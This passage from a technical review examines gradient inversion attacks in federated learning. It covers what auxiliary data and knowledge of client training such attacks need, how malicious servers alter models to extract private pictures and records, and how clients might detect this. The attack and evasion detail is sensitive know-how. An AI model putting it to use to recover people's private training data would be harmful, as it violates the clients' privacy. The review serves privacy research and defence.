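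Repeating the attack from different starting points, as TabLeak does for tables, would show which features recur. But runs that share a generator might also repeat features that the generator often produces, whether or not they are in the client's picture.

Small details in reconstructions are especially unreliable. In Du and colleagues' tests, a BigGAN search and a pixel search with total variation and BatchNorm statistics both failed to recover the time shown on clocks. On ImageNet pictures containing numbers or text, both recovered the background but no legible characters. Du and colleagues say this is because the gradient mostly reflects features that distinguish classes, and because the generator learns what a class looks like rather than the details of individual pictures. A generator will add hands to a clock face to make it look realistic, so the attacker may read a time that has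 nothing to do with the private photo.

### What each generator method depends on

Guo and colleagues divide generator attacks by what the attacker adjusts or trains, and tested one example of each.

| What the attacker adjusts or trains | Example | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent vector | GGL | A generator trained on similar pictures | Sharp pictures with similar content |
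| The generator's parameters | CI-Net | Sigmoid activations in the client's model | The actual picture, at medium quality |
| A network that inverts gradients | LTI | An auxiliary dataset | The actual picture, at low quality |

CI-Net keeps a random latent vector fixed and adjusts the generator's parameters until the gradients match. It worked on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations and failed when Guo and colleagues used other activations, including ReLU. They found that most inputs to the activation function were between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid curve is close to a straight line, and suggest that this makes the network easier to invert. Few current image models use sigmoid activations, so a client can avoid this attack by using a standard network.

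Guo and colleagues extend this finding to all attacks that adjust a generator's parameters, which is too broad. GIAS first finds a good z for a pretrained generator, then adjusts the generator's parameters. Fang and colleagues got good results with it on a ResNet-18, which normally uses ReLU rather than sigmoid. The dependence on sigmoid may be specific to CI-Net or to attacks that don't start from a pretrained generator.

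### When the data do not match

Du and colleagues tested an attack that uses an ImageNet generator on out-of-distribution pictures from four collections: textures, objects, scenes with complex backgrounds, and pictures in various artistic styles. They paired each picture with an ImageNet picture that had a similar label. In the pairs they show, the LPIPS was much lower for the ImageNet picture. For example, the attack reconstructed separate, transparent bubbles better than dense blue ones, and it did badly on guitars in paintings and cartoons. Because these are selected examples rather than averages, they illustrate how the attack fails but don't measure how often it does.

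Mismatches also occur within a single dataset. When Li and colleagues used GGL to attack an ImageNet picture of a person with a Bernese mountain dog, the reconstruction showed only the dog, because few pictures of that breed in the training data include people. In another reconstruction, an object faced a different direction than in the original.

GIFD handles unfamiliar styles better because it can adjust the generator's inner features. Fang and colleagues tested it with the same ImageNet generator on guitars, elephants and horses in paintings, photos and cartoons. On paintings, GIFD scored 19.3 decibels and GIAS 17.3, while Geiping's attack, which uses no generator, scored 18.3. On cartoons, GIFD was 3.8 decibels ahead of GIAS. The test used 15 hand-picked pictures per style, all of objects that ImageNet already includes, which is narrow support for their claim that attackers can "safely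 relax" the assumption of matching data. Objects missing from the generator's training data would be a harder test.

GUIDE's experiment with FFHQ is the closest to what a real server might do, because the auxiliary and private faces came from separate collections. Its denoiser reduced the DreamSim score by 46% on the original collection and by 32% on FFHQ. The two collections are still similar, since both contain clear face photos.

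### GI-PIP and smaller datasets

In *GI-PIP*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that training a generator takes more data than a server could plausibly have. They assume the server holds only a small dataset, about the size of a test set, which it might reasonably keep to maintain the shared model's performance.

GI-PIP doesn't generate pictures. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to restore it. An autoencoder A that has trained on ordinary pictures restores ordinary patches well and noisy patches badly, so the restoration error measures how unusual a picture is:

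R(x) = ‖A(x) − x‖²

The attack adds this penalty to gradient matching with total variation and optimizes the pixels directly. The penalty discourages pictures unlike anything in the auxiliary data but doesn't rule them out, so the gradient can still lead to one.

The table gives PSNR on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The attacker knew the labels, and the client's model was an untrained ResNet-18. GI-PIP and GIAS were both trained on ImageNet's validation set, which is 3.8% of the data.

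| Attack | Single pictures | Batches of 4 | Batches of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping's attack, no auxiliary data | 16.66 | 13.69 | 12.96 |
| GIAS | 15.08 | 13.36 | 12.91 |
| GI-PIP | 18.15 | 16.12 | 15.54 |

With this little data, GIAS did worse than an attack with no auxiliary data. It overtook GI-PIP only when both had more than 70% of ImageNet. No later study appears to have repeated this comparison, so the gap between 3.8% and 70% is based on one set of experiments with particular generators.

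Even 3.8% of ImageNet is about 50,000 pictures, and they cover the same 1,000 classes as the private ones. A company could collect that many everyday photographs, but few organizations have 50,000 scans of an uncommon disease. The reconstructions are still rough, with an average LPIPS of 0.52 for batches of four.

Sun and colleagues tested mismatched data by training both attacks on five kinds of animal from CIFAR-10. The scores are again PSNR.

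| Private pictures | GIAS | GI-PIP |
|---|---|---|
| The same five animals | 16.44 | 18.62 |
| Persian cats from ImageNet | 13.34 | 16.88 |
| Trucks from CIFAR-10 | 9.43 | 13.12 |

GI-PIP's score fell by 5.5 decibels when the private pictures changed from animals to trucks, and GIAS's fell by 7.0. The animal scores are close to those in the main experiments with batches of four. If this test also used batches of four, both attacks did worse on trucks than Geiping's attack, which averaged 15.32 decibels on CIFAR-10 without auxiliary data.

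GI-PIP's penalty can also introduce false content. When Sun and colleagues gave it too much weight while reconstructing an image of a dog next to a cage, the cage's texture filled the reconstruction and the dog disappeared.

### Auxiliary data from the same collection

Sun and colleagues also object that GIAS and GGL use generators trained on a dataset's entire training set. In federated learning, the clients hold the training data and the server doesn't, so training a generator this way assumes access to data the attack is meant to recover.

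The worst case is a generator trained on the picture under attack, because it may have memorized the picture. A close match would then not show that the gradient leaked it. The experiments described here mostly avoid this problem. Li and colleagues attacked only pictures that were not in the generator's training data. Wu and colleagues trained on the training pictures and attacked test pictures. GUIDE used different pictures for training and attack and, for VGGFace2, different people.

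Even when the attacker's pictures are kept separate from the client's, the two sets can be unusually similar if they come from the same collection. Two parts of CelebA contain different photos, but one team selected, cropped and aligned them all in the same way. Two parts of ImageNet have the same 1,000 classes. A server that gathers its own pictures would rarely match a client's data so closely. The main scores for GGL, LTI, GUIDE and GI-PIP all come from splitting one collection, so they probably overstate how well these attacks would work with data from elsewhere. Scores were lower in the tests on FFHQ faces and Persian cats, where the attacker's data and the client's came from different collections.

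### Where similar data are available

GUIDE's assumption that a server can find suitable public data is convincing for faces. FFHQ, CelebA and VGGFace2 are available to researchers, and a denoiser trained on one collection still helped with another. The assumption is also plausible for common objects, animals and street scenes. For these tasks, the server may not need to train anything, because public generators such as BigGAN exist.

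Guo and colleagues object that a server may not know how the clients' data are distributed. For example, it may know that clients classify photos of skin without knowing which skin tones, cameras or conditions are common among them. LTI's results suggest the server may not need to know the exact distribution, since 250 relevant pictures among thousands of others were enough in one experiment. But that experiment used single 32 × 32 pictures and a tiny network, and nobody has shown that the same proportion would be enough for medical scans.

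Auxiliary data are harder for the attacker to get in finance and healthcare. Sun and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough data in either field, and Fan and colleagues make the same point about areas where data are scarce. But some medical data are public, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues could take their average chest X-ray from a public collection. A hospital that runs the server could also use its own patients' scans. A company's internal records and data on rare diseases often have no public counterpart, and the client may be the only organization with a large collection.

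Public scans of common conditions may not help an attacker reconstruct scans of rare ones. A generator trained mostly on ordinary chest X-rays could leave out a rare abnormality, as GGL left out the person next to the dog, and produce a sharp, realistic scan of a healthy chest.

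## Knowledge of the client's training procedure

To test a guess, an attacker has to reproduce the client's training, and normalization is only one part of that. If the client took one plain gradient step, one gradient calculation is enough to reproduce it. A FedAvg client may take hundreds of steps, and the attacker then needs to know their number and size, among other things.

### Why an update is not a gradient

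As the first section explained, a FedAvg update adds up gradients that the client computed at successive models. If w_0 is the model the server sent and U is the number of steps, the update is

w_U − w_0 = −η · (g_1(w_0) + g_2(w_1) + … + g_U(w_(U−1)))

The same data can produce different gradients at different training steps because the model changes between steps. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts w · x, the correct answer for the client's only sample is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient is then w · x². The private input x is 2, the starting weight is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. In the first step, the gradient is 1 × 4 = 4, which lowers the weight to 0.6. In the second step, the gradient is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which lowers the weight to 0.36.

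The server sees only the weights 1 and 0.36. If it knows the correct answer and that x is positive, its guess for x depends on what it assumes about the training:

| The server's assumption | Its guess for x |
|---|---|
| One step | 2.53 |
| Two equal steps, both computed at the starting weight | 1.79 |
| Two successive steps | 2.00 |
| Two successive steps, but with a learning rate of 0.2 | 1.41 |
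| Four successive steps | 1.50 |

Only the third assumption gives the right answer, but it also gives a wrong one, and the server has to choose between them. An input of 4 would also take the weight from 1 to 0.36, because the first step would overshoot to −0.6 and the second would bring the weight back up. With a single gradient, there would be only one positive solution.

The error almost disappears when the steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight ends at 0.992016, and a server that assumes two equal steps guesses 1.998.

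Many attacks divide the update by the learning rate and treat the result as a gradient. *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (Wang et al.) points out that this also fails if clients use momentum, weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly at each step) or a learning rate that changes during training. All three are routine. If the client in the example used a momentum of 0.9, its second step would include nine tenths of the first, and the weight would fall to 0 instead of 0.36. A server that assumed two plain steps would guess 3.16.

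### Simulating the client's training

The alternative is to compare whole updates. Geiping and colleagues did this for short local training, and Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, extended it to clients that train for several epochs with many batches in each. Their attack works as follows:

1. Estimate how many of the client's samples have each label.
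2. Create random dummy pictures and divide them into batches.
3. Starting from the model the server sent out, train on the dummy batches with the client's settings.
4. Measure the cosine distance between the resulting update and the client's update.
5. Work back through all the simulated steps to find how each pixel affects that distance, and adjust the pixels to reduce it.
6. Repeat from step 3.

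The simulation produces its own intermediate models. As the dummy pictures improve, these models get closer to the ones the client passed through, so the server doesn't need to see the client's. But step 3 requires several facts about the client:

- The learning rate, and any schedule for changing it, determine how far the model moves at each step.
- The batch size and number of epochs, together with the number of samples, give the number of steps.
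- The optimizer's settings, such as momentum and weight decay, determine how each gradient changes the weights.
- The sample order determines which pictures the client used at each intermediate model.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *AGIC*, avoid the simulation by treating all the client's mini-batches as one large batch and computing its gradient at the starting model, as in the second assumption in the table. They used a client learning rate of 0.0001 and warn against using the method when the model changes drastically at each step, as it might with a learning rate of 0.01.

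With small steps, the shortcut reduces reconstruction quality very little. Xu and colleagues tested it on clients that took four steps on one picture each. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the basic version scored within 0.15 decibels of Geiping's attack, which simulated the steps. A version that gave the network's later layers more weight did better on all three datasets, but that change is unrelated to local steps.

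Du and colleagues cite this attack as needing the client's training details. Xu and colleagues divide the update by the learning rate, but they then compare gradients by cosine distance, which ignores their length, so the division has no effect on the search. The attacker has to know that the steps were small but doesn't need to know their exact size.

### Handling an unknown sample order

Even a server that sets every parameter wouldn't normally know how a client shuffled its data. Dimitrov and colleagues divide the dummy pictures' labels into random batches and keep that division throughout the attack. They found that most divisions lead to similar weights at the end of an epoch. This makes sense when the steps are small, because each batch's gradient is almost the same whether the client processes it early or late.

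A second problem is that the client reshuffles its pictures between epochs. The seventh picture in one epoch may be the thirty-first in the next, so the attacker doesn't know which dummy pictures from different epochs should be the same. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore create a separate set of dummy pictures for each epoch, which means 500 dummies for a client that trains on 50 pictures for ten epochs.

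The attack links the sets of dummy pictures from different epochs using the fact that each private picture appears exactly once per epoch. Any quantity that doesn't depend on order, such as the average of all the pictures, must therefore be the same in every epoch, so the attack adds a penalty when the average dummy picture differs between epochs. At the end, it matches the most similar dummy pictures across epochs and averages them, which removes much of the noise.

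Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on FEMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits and letters. With ten epochs, the penalty raised the share of pictures recovered from 50.6% to 65.5%. Telling the attacker how many samples of each label were in every batch raised it only to 68.2%.

Reshuffling even helped the attacker slightly. The attack recovered 65.5% of the pictures when clients reshuffled them every epoch and 60.7% when clients kept the same batches. Dimitrov and colleagues think this is because reshuffling groups each picture with different ones every epoch, which makes the picture easier to separate from the others.

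The server can also combine updates from different rounds if the client reuses its data. Xu and colleagues first reconstruct each update's pictures separately, then match similar ones across rounds and reconstruct them again using both updates. For CIFAR-100, the matching was about 98% correct when each update came from one picture and about 70% correct for batches of four. In the single-picture case, PSNR was 21.5 decibels with both updates, compared with 20.4 for the better update alone.

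### How much the settings are worth

Du and colleagues measured how local steps affect an attacker who treats the update as a single gradient. The client trained repeatedly on the same four CIFAR-10 images. Between one step and eight, LPIPS (lower is better for the attacker) rose from 0.019 to 0.252 for an attack using gradient matching and total variation, and from 0.075 to 0.198 for an attack using an image generator.

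They also derive a formula in which every gradient after the first adds to the reconstruction error. The formula applies to an attacker who divides the update by the learning rate but not by the number of steps. This is the first assumption in the one-weight example, where the guess was off by 0.53. Dividing by the number of steps as well reduced the error to 0.21, so the formula overstates the error for an attacker who makes this simple correction.

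In a second experiment, Du and colleagues tested whether knowing the client's training settings helps an attacker. Clients trained for one epoch in mini-batches of four pictures. One attacker knew the settings and could simulate the steps, while the other treated all the pictures as one batch and took one step. The table gives LPIPS for gradient matching with total variation on CIFAR-10.

| Number of mini-batches | Settings known | Settings unknown |
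|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.108 |
| 6 | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| 8 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.145 |

Knowing the settings improved the score by at most 0.009, and in two rows the attacker with less information did slightly better. Both attackers did worse as the number of mini-batches grew. But the number of pictures also grew, from eight to 40 in the rows shown, so the extra steps may explain only part of the decline. Xu and colleagues kept the number of pictures at eight and still found that splitting them across more steps lowered reconstruction quality.

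Dimitrov and colleagues got a very different result for longer training. Each client had 50 pictures, used batches of five, and trained a small, initially untrained convolutional network with a learning rate of 0.004. The attacker knew the labels. The table gives the percentage of pictures recovered, counting a picture as recovered if its PSNR was above 20 decibels for FEMNIST or above 19 for CIFAR-100.

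| Dataset | Epochs | Local steps | Training simulated | Update treated as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 1 | 10 | 42.3 | 37.7 |
| FEMNIST | 5 | 50 | 63.1 | 13.7 |
| FEMNIST | 10 | 100 | 65.5 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 10 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 50 | 55.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 100 | 58.8 | 0.4 |

In both studies, simulating the client's training adds little when the client trains for only one epoch. Du and colleagues' mini-batch test didn't go beyond one epoch. Over ten epochs, the model moves far enough from its starting point that an attacker who ignores the movement recovers almost nothing, while one who simulates it does better than after a single epoch. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that extra epochs help the simulating attacker because each picture contributes to the update several times.

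More local training is therefore an unreliable defence against a server that knows the settings, though it still has some effect if each step uses very little data. With 500 steps and one picture per batch, the simulation recovered 49.5% of the FEMNIST pictures and 12.2% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. These figures fell to 21.4% and 6.7% when the labels also had to be inferred.

Some settings matter more than others. In another test, clients trained on 50 pictures for five epochs with batches of five, which takes 50 steps. Attackers that knew the number of steps but assumed the wrong number of epochs and the wrong batch size recovered between 51.0% and 55.8% of the FEMNIST pictures, compared with 63.1% with the right values. An attacker that wrongly assumed the client had used all 50 pictures in every step recovered 52.0%. An attacker that didn't simulate the client's training at all recovered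 13.7%.

Most of the benefit therefore came from following the model through roughly the right sequence of changes. But the attacker in this test knew the correct learning rate and total number of steps, and the client used plain gradient steps. Dimitrov and colleagues didn't test cases where those assumptions are wrong. The one-weight example suggests that such mistakes could make the reconstruction much worse, although an attack that uses cosine distance would avoid the part of the error that affects only the update's length.

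### Initial weights and the stage of training

The server always knows the model it sends out, but some attacks work well only when that model is in an unusual state. Wang and colleagues found an extra step in the code for the 2019 attack and several of its successors, including Geiping's. This step sets the network's weights to random numbers spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, by default uses a range that narrows as a layer's number of inputs grows. For a layer with 400 inputs, the range is −0.05 to 0.05, a tenth as wide.

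The error signal reaches the early layers through the weights of the later ones, so larger weights tend to produce larger gradients there. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of the 2019 attack on single CIFAR-10 pictures, using three random starting points and judging the results by eye. The reconstructions were very noisy with PyTorch's default weights and hardly recognizable with a pretrained network. Even with the wide weights, success depended on the starting point.

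Later attacks don't necessarily need wide weights. Du and colleagues got an LPIPS of 0.019 on batches of four with PyTorch's default initialization. A server could choose wide weights to make clients' updates more revealing, but it would then be an active server.

Training the model usually makes attacks harder. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds and attacked them in every round. On VGG-11, an older convolutional network, PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. According to them, the search is more likely to get stuck in a trained network because small changes to a picture can change the gradient abruptly. Wang and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that gradients shrink as the loss approaches its minimum.

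Du and colleagues overstate the effect of training when they conclude that attacks work "exclusively" in the early stages. Dimitrov and colleagues' attack recovered 65.5% of FEMNIST images in round 1, 58.8% in round 6 and 38.4% in round 11. Without the penalty that links the epochs, the recovery rate fell from 50.6% in round 1 to 7.4% in round 11, so how quickly the threat fades depends on the attack. It also depends on the network, since training weakened Geiping's attack on a ResNet but not on a small network.

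Researchers also disagree about how often real training starts with an untrained model. Wang and colleagues say starting from a pretrained one is more common. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 89 papers on federated learning in medicine, in which 45 used random weights, 16 used predetermined parameters and only seven used pretrained weights. The rest didn't discuss it. These are research papers and cover only one field, but they suggest untrained models are common in medicine.

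The server can save every update and attack the most revealing ones later, so further training does not protect a client that took part in the first round. However, a client that joins after hundreds of rounds never sends an update computed on the untrained model.

### Who knows the settings

In Du and colleagues' ranking, these settings are largely unavailable to the server, while Fan and colleagues treated the learning rate and batch size as known. In *GUIDE*, the server also knows the number of local iterations. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026), which presents an attack on FedAvg, lists only the starting weights, the final weights and the number of samples as observable by the server.

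Du and colleagues are right that clients don't have to disclose their training settings, since the server can average models without knowing the settings. But the server may know them anyway. A company that writes the training software for its users' phones knows the learning rate and optimizer because it chose them. A hospital that runs its own training code could choose different settings and keep them private, unless the partners had agreed on common ones.

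Fan and colleagues also collected the default batch sizes in introductory examples for six federated learning frameworks.

| Framework | Batch size in examples |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA FLARE | 4–32 |
| Flower | 32–64 |
| Substra | 32 |
| OpenFL | 32 |
| PySyft | 64 |
| TensorFlow Federated | 20 |

These defaults make the settings easier to guess, though they don't show who chooses them in a working system. Fan and colleagues suspect that most medical studies keep the recommended values, since many describe their parameters only vaguely. They also found that clients most commonly train for one local step or one local epoch. Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the batch size and number of epochs could run the attack with several values and keep the best reconstruction. A real server could choose the values that let it match the client's update most closely.

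Keeping the settings secret protects some clients much more than others. A client that trains for many epochs could gain a lot by hiding its learning rate, optimizer and number of steps, because an attacker who can't simulate the training may recover very little. Dimitrov and colleagues' results suggest that if the client hides only the batch size and number of epochs, the server could still recover about half the pictures in an easy case. A client that trains for one epoch with a small learning rate gains almost nothing from secrecy, because the server can treat its update as a single gradient and do nearly as well.

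## Auxiliary data used by servers that alter the model

The attacks described so far use whatever a client's update reveals. An active server chooses a model that makes the update reveal more. Altering the model can replace much of the auxiliary information that passive attacks depend on, although the early designs still needed some data to predict how a feature such as brightness varies across the client's pictures.

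### Separating samples with cut-offs

A server can recover a sample exactly by division when that sample alone activates a neuron, which happens by chance in an ordinary network. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) measured how often this works in untrained networks with 1,000 first-layer neurons. From batches of 100, division recovered about 6% of MNIST digits, 26% of CIFAR-10 images and 22% of ImageNet images.

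*Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) introduced a layer that makes this happen far more often. Every neuron in the layer measures the same quantity, such as a picture's average brightness, but each has a different cut-off and responds only to pictures above it. Two neurons with neighbouring cut-offs respond to the same pictures, except those with brightness between the two cut-offs. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of the pictures in that interval. If there is just one, the division returns an exact copy of it.

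The server has to choose the cut-offs before it receives the update, so it needs to know which values are common. Suppose the brightness quartiles for some kind of picture are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the client's batch contains four such pictures with brightnesses of 0.32, 0.44, 0.53 and 0.71.

| Cut-offs | Pictures in each interval, darkest first | Pictures isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 (equally common intervals) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
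| 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 (equally wide intervals) | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0 |

With the second set of cut-offs, the server gets two blends of two pictures each.

Even well-placed cut-offs often fail when there are so few of them. With four equally common intervals, four random pictures all land in different intervals only 9% of the time. In general, with k equally common intervals and n pictures, each picture is alone in its interval with probability (1 − 1/k)^(n−1), which is 61% for 64 pictures and 128 intervals.

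Fowl and colleagues tested this size on ImageNet. They identified 42 of the 64 pictures when they assumed brightness follows a normal distribution, and 46 when they assumed a Laplace distribution, which fits photographs better. Measuring a wave-like pattern instead of brightness raised the number to 51. These counts appear to come from a single batch, so the differences between them are weak evidence, but the counts suggest a roughly correct distribution is enough.

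The server can easily get such a distribution. A sample of 0.1% of ImageNet gave a close estimate of the distribution of brightness. A random combination of all the pixel values in a picture is approximately normally distributed whatever the pictures show, and an attack using one identified 48 of the 64 pictures. The same approach recovered 110 of 128 passages of Wikipedia text exactly. An image generator, by contrast, has to learn what the client's pictures look like.

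### What the early designs need and recover

Boenisch and colleagues set the weights of an existing layer, rather than adding one, so that each neuron rarely activates. A single setting controls how rarely. If neurons activate too rarely, they transmit nothing, and if they activate too often, they mix samples. With the best value of this setting, the attack recovered 45.7% of the images in an ImageNet batch of 100, but changing the value by 1% or less cut recovery to about 5%.

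The attacker therefore needs data to tune the setting on, and Boenisch and colleagues assume one batch like the client's. Other data sometimes work equally well. The setting they tuned on ImageNet was also the best for Open Images, another photo collection, where it recovered 44% of the photos. But the setting they tuned on CIFAR-10 recovered only 26% of house-number photos, compared with 40% for the best setting and 22% for an unaltered model. They also found that a server could tune the attack on samples that leak by chance in an earlier round.

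*Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) alters only the last layer. The changes first make one class produce nearly all of the gradient, then one picture within that class. The second step uses a cut-off on one of the network's internal features, so the server needs to know how that feature is distributed.

Diana and colleagues list this attack among those that assume an auxiliary dataset similar to the client's data. Wen and colleagues say that it needs no such dataset, because the server can get the information it needs from the clients, by working out the average value of the feature from each client's update and combining these averages. The server must also run an ordinary gradient leakage attack on the isolated gradient, so the assumptions of passive attacks may still apply.

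SEER, the attack in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2023), uses the most auxiliary data. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, which it keeps. The decoder learns to cancel every picture's contribution to the gradient except that of one with a chosen property, such as the brightest in the batch, and to reconstruct that picture from what remains.

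A fixed brightness cut-off isolates exactly one picture in only about 37% of large batches, even when it is set optimally. SEER does better on networks with BatchNorm layers. In these networks, each picture's features depend on the rest of the batch, so the attack can pick out the brightest picture without a fixed cut-off.

| Attack | What the server alters | Auxiliary information | Private batch | Recovered |
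|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues | Adds a layer, unless the model has a suitable one | Distribution of one quantity | 64 ImageNet pictures | 66–80% of the pictures |
| Boenisch and colleagues | Weights, mainly in one fully connected layer | One batch of similar data | 100 pictures | 46% (ImageNet) or 54% (CIFAR-10 and MNIST) of the pictures |
| Wen and colleagues | Last layer's parameters | Distribution of one feature, estimated from clients | 128 CIFAR-10 pictures | One picture, from 77% of batches |
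| Garov and colleagues | Weights throughout the model | A training dataset | 512 CIFAR-10 pictures | One picture, from 88% of batches |
| Garov and colleagues | Weights throughout the model | A training dataset | 64 ImageNet pictures | One picture, from 82% of batches |

The figure for Wen's attack comes from tests by Garov and colleagues, who counted a picture as recovered if its PSNR was above 19 decibels. Boenisch and colleagues counted only exact copies. The percentages also measure different things, because 46% of a batch of 100 is 46 pictures, while SEER recovers at most one picture from a batch of 512.

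SEER needs a dataset, but it doesn't have to match the client's data closely. After training on CIFAR-10, SEER recovered a picture from 93.5% of CIFAR-10 batches, 80.2% of batches from TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and 98.0% of batches of skin-lesion photos. GI-PIP did much worse when its auxiliary data didn't match the client's.

This is probably because SEER's decoder for small pictures is a single linear layer. It has little capacity to store what pictures look like, so it mostly learns to reverse the way the altered model encodes them. Skin photos are also fairly uniform, which probably makes it easier to reach a good PSNR. Still, the result weakens the argument that the scarcity of medical data protects clients, since this attacker used pictures of animals and vehicles.

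### Replacing the data with repeated rounds

In April 2026, Diana and colleagues presented an attack that requires only the bounds on each feature. A server usually knows these, because it has to tell clients how to scale their data. The attack searches for the samples instead of predicting where they lie. It starts with cut-offs spread over the whole possible range, discards the empty intervals, and divides the others more finely in the next round.

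The server also has to know when to stop dividing. An earlier attack by the same group kept dividing until the intervals reached a chosen width, so it could leave two close samples in the same interval and return a blend of them. In a test on 2,048 census records, it recovered nearly 1,000 after four rounds, but 30% of its output was wrong and the attacker couldn't tell which part.

The new attack certifies each reconstruction by changing the later layers between rounds, which changes the samples' error signals. A sample that is alone in its interval then gives gradients of different lengths along the same line, such as (1, 1.5) and (2, 3). The two samples from the first section, (2, 3) and (4, 1), have a combined weight gradient of (7, 3) when their error signals are 0.5 and 1.5. If both signals are 1 in the next round, the gradient is (6, 4), which points in a different direction. The full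 test also handles intervals that the server has divided between rounds. If the arithmetic is exact and the samples in an interval are linearly independent, the test is wrong with probability zero.

The attack recovered all 2,048 census records within 11 rounds and certified them by round 12, with no false reconstructions. It also recovered complete sets of house sales and CIFAR-10 pictures. Rounding errors prevented full recovery of HARUS, a set of phone motion measurements.

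These results require the client to compute one gradient on the same full dataset in every round. Under FedAvg, the certificate is less reliable because the cut-offs shift during local training. With 1,024 records, one local epoch and batches of 512, the attack recovered about 804 records after 30 rounds but also accepted 182 false ones. With five epochs and batches of 128, it recovered about 259.

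### One round, with and without an auxiliary batch

A phone may take part in only one round, which rules out a search of this kind. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, from September 2026, describes an attack that needs only one round. Once the attack has recovered a sample and its label, it computes that sample's contribution to every neuron and subtracts it, which may leave another sample as the only one still contributing to some neuron.

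In the first section's example, one neuron gave the sums (7.0, 3.0) and 2.0. If a different neuron had isolated (4, 1), the server could subtract that sample's share, (6.0, 1.5) and 1.5, leaving (1.0, 1.5) and 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives (2, 3). Before subtracting, the attack checks that the candidate and one of the possible labels reproduce the observed gradient, because subtracting a blend of samples would spoil every later step.

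This works on unaltered models when batches are small. For larger batches, an active server can adjust how many samples activate each neuron so that the chain of subtractions continues for longer. One variant sets these numbers using a single auxiliary batch, while the other uses no data and assumes that features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are nearly independent. The table gives the percentage of samples the server recovers with a two-layer network in each case.

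| Private data | Batch size | Unaltered model | Altered, no auxiliary data | Altered, one auxiliary batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 21.5 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 350 | 13.0 | 69.1 | 98.7 |
| HARUS | 300 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 100 |

On ImageNet batches of 300, the variant without data recovered 98%, compared with 11.9% for the unaltered model. On HARUS, this variant gained almost nothing, probably because measurements from one phone's sensors are closely related and don't fit its assumptions. The improvement on HARUS came entirely from the auxiliary batch. That batch came from the same dataset's test split, and the paper doesn't test a batch from another source.

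The need for auxiliary data therefore depends on what else the server can do. Feature bounds are enough if the server has a dozen rounds and the client reuses its data. If the server has only one round, general assumptions may be enough for photographs, but other data can require a matching batch. In Du and colleagues' ranking, feature bounds would count as an easily accessible prior, while altering the model is at Level 5. These attacks require less knowledge, but the server has to break the rules and risk discovery.

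### Whether clients can detect the changes

Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both think clients can easily detect malicious servers. This is a fair view of several early designs. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Fowl's layer contains many identical rows of weights. Fowl and colleagues accept that a client could look for this pattern but argue that a server could disguise it.

In a systematic study of detection, Garov and colleagues concluded that clients could catch every earlier attack of the two main types. Attacks that recover exact copies by dividing gradients work only if the original picture reaches a fully connected layer. In a convolutional network, the server must therefore add such a layer at the front or make the convolutions copy their input unchanged. The second option changes about 98% of the weights in a ResNet-18 and leaves filters with a single non-zero entry,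 which honest training doesn't produce.

Attacks like Wen's make one sample dominate the gradient, and a client can measure this before it sends anything. For each layer, Garov and colleagues' test divides the size of the largest single-sample gradient by the sum of the sizes of the others. Sizes of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give 3/5 = 0.6, while sizes of 40, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give 80. The client can skip the round if any layer's value is unusually high. The test sometimes flags an overfitted model from an honest server, but that model also exposes the dominant sample.

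They then ran the attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 batches of 128 images and applied their checks. The strongest version of Wen's attack succeeded on 77 batches but escaped detection on only four of those. Weaker versions were not much stealthier, and one succeeded on 63 batches and escaped detection on eight. SEER succeeded on 90 and escaped detection every time, because the separation happens inside the secret decoder and the client's gradients look normal.

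That result shows only that SEER passes checks its designers knew about. In 2023 they saw no clear way to detect it, but expected that better methods might be able to. Carletti and colleagues' 2025 checks did detect recent attacks, so an attack that passes existing checks may still fail later ones.

There is less evidence on this point for the two 2026 attacks. Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the model without checking it. Their attack gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, the kind of repetition that Boenisch and colleagues noticed in Fowl's layer. The single-round attack mainly changes the first layer's biases, which may be harder to spot, but the paper reports no detection test.

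These checks also depend on someone running them. A hospital with its own training code can inspect a model before using it, but a phone user usually can't. If the server's operator also wrote the app, the operator would be checking itself. Boenisch and colleagues add that a server could target a few clients in a few rounds and behave honestly otherwise. That strategy suits SEER and the single-round attack better than Diana and colleagues' search, which sends the same client about a dozen altered models, any of which it could notice.

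## What the attacks cost to run

Attacks that recover samples by division need very little computation. Gradient matching takes far longer because the attacker has to compute a new gradient for every guess. Fan and colleagues argue against relying on auxiliary information partly because they think attacks that use it are often complicated and need a lot of computation.

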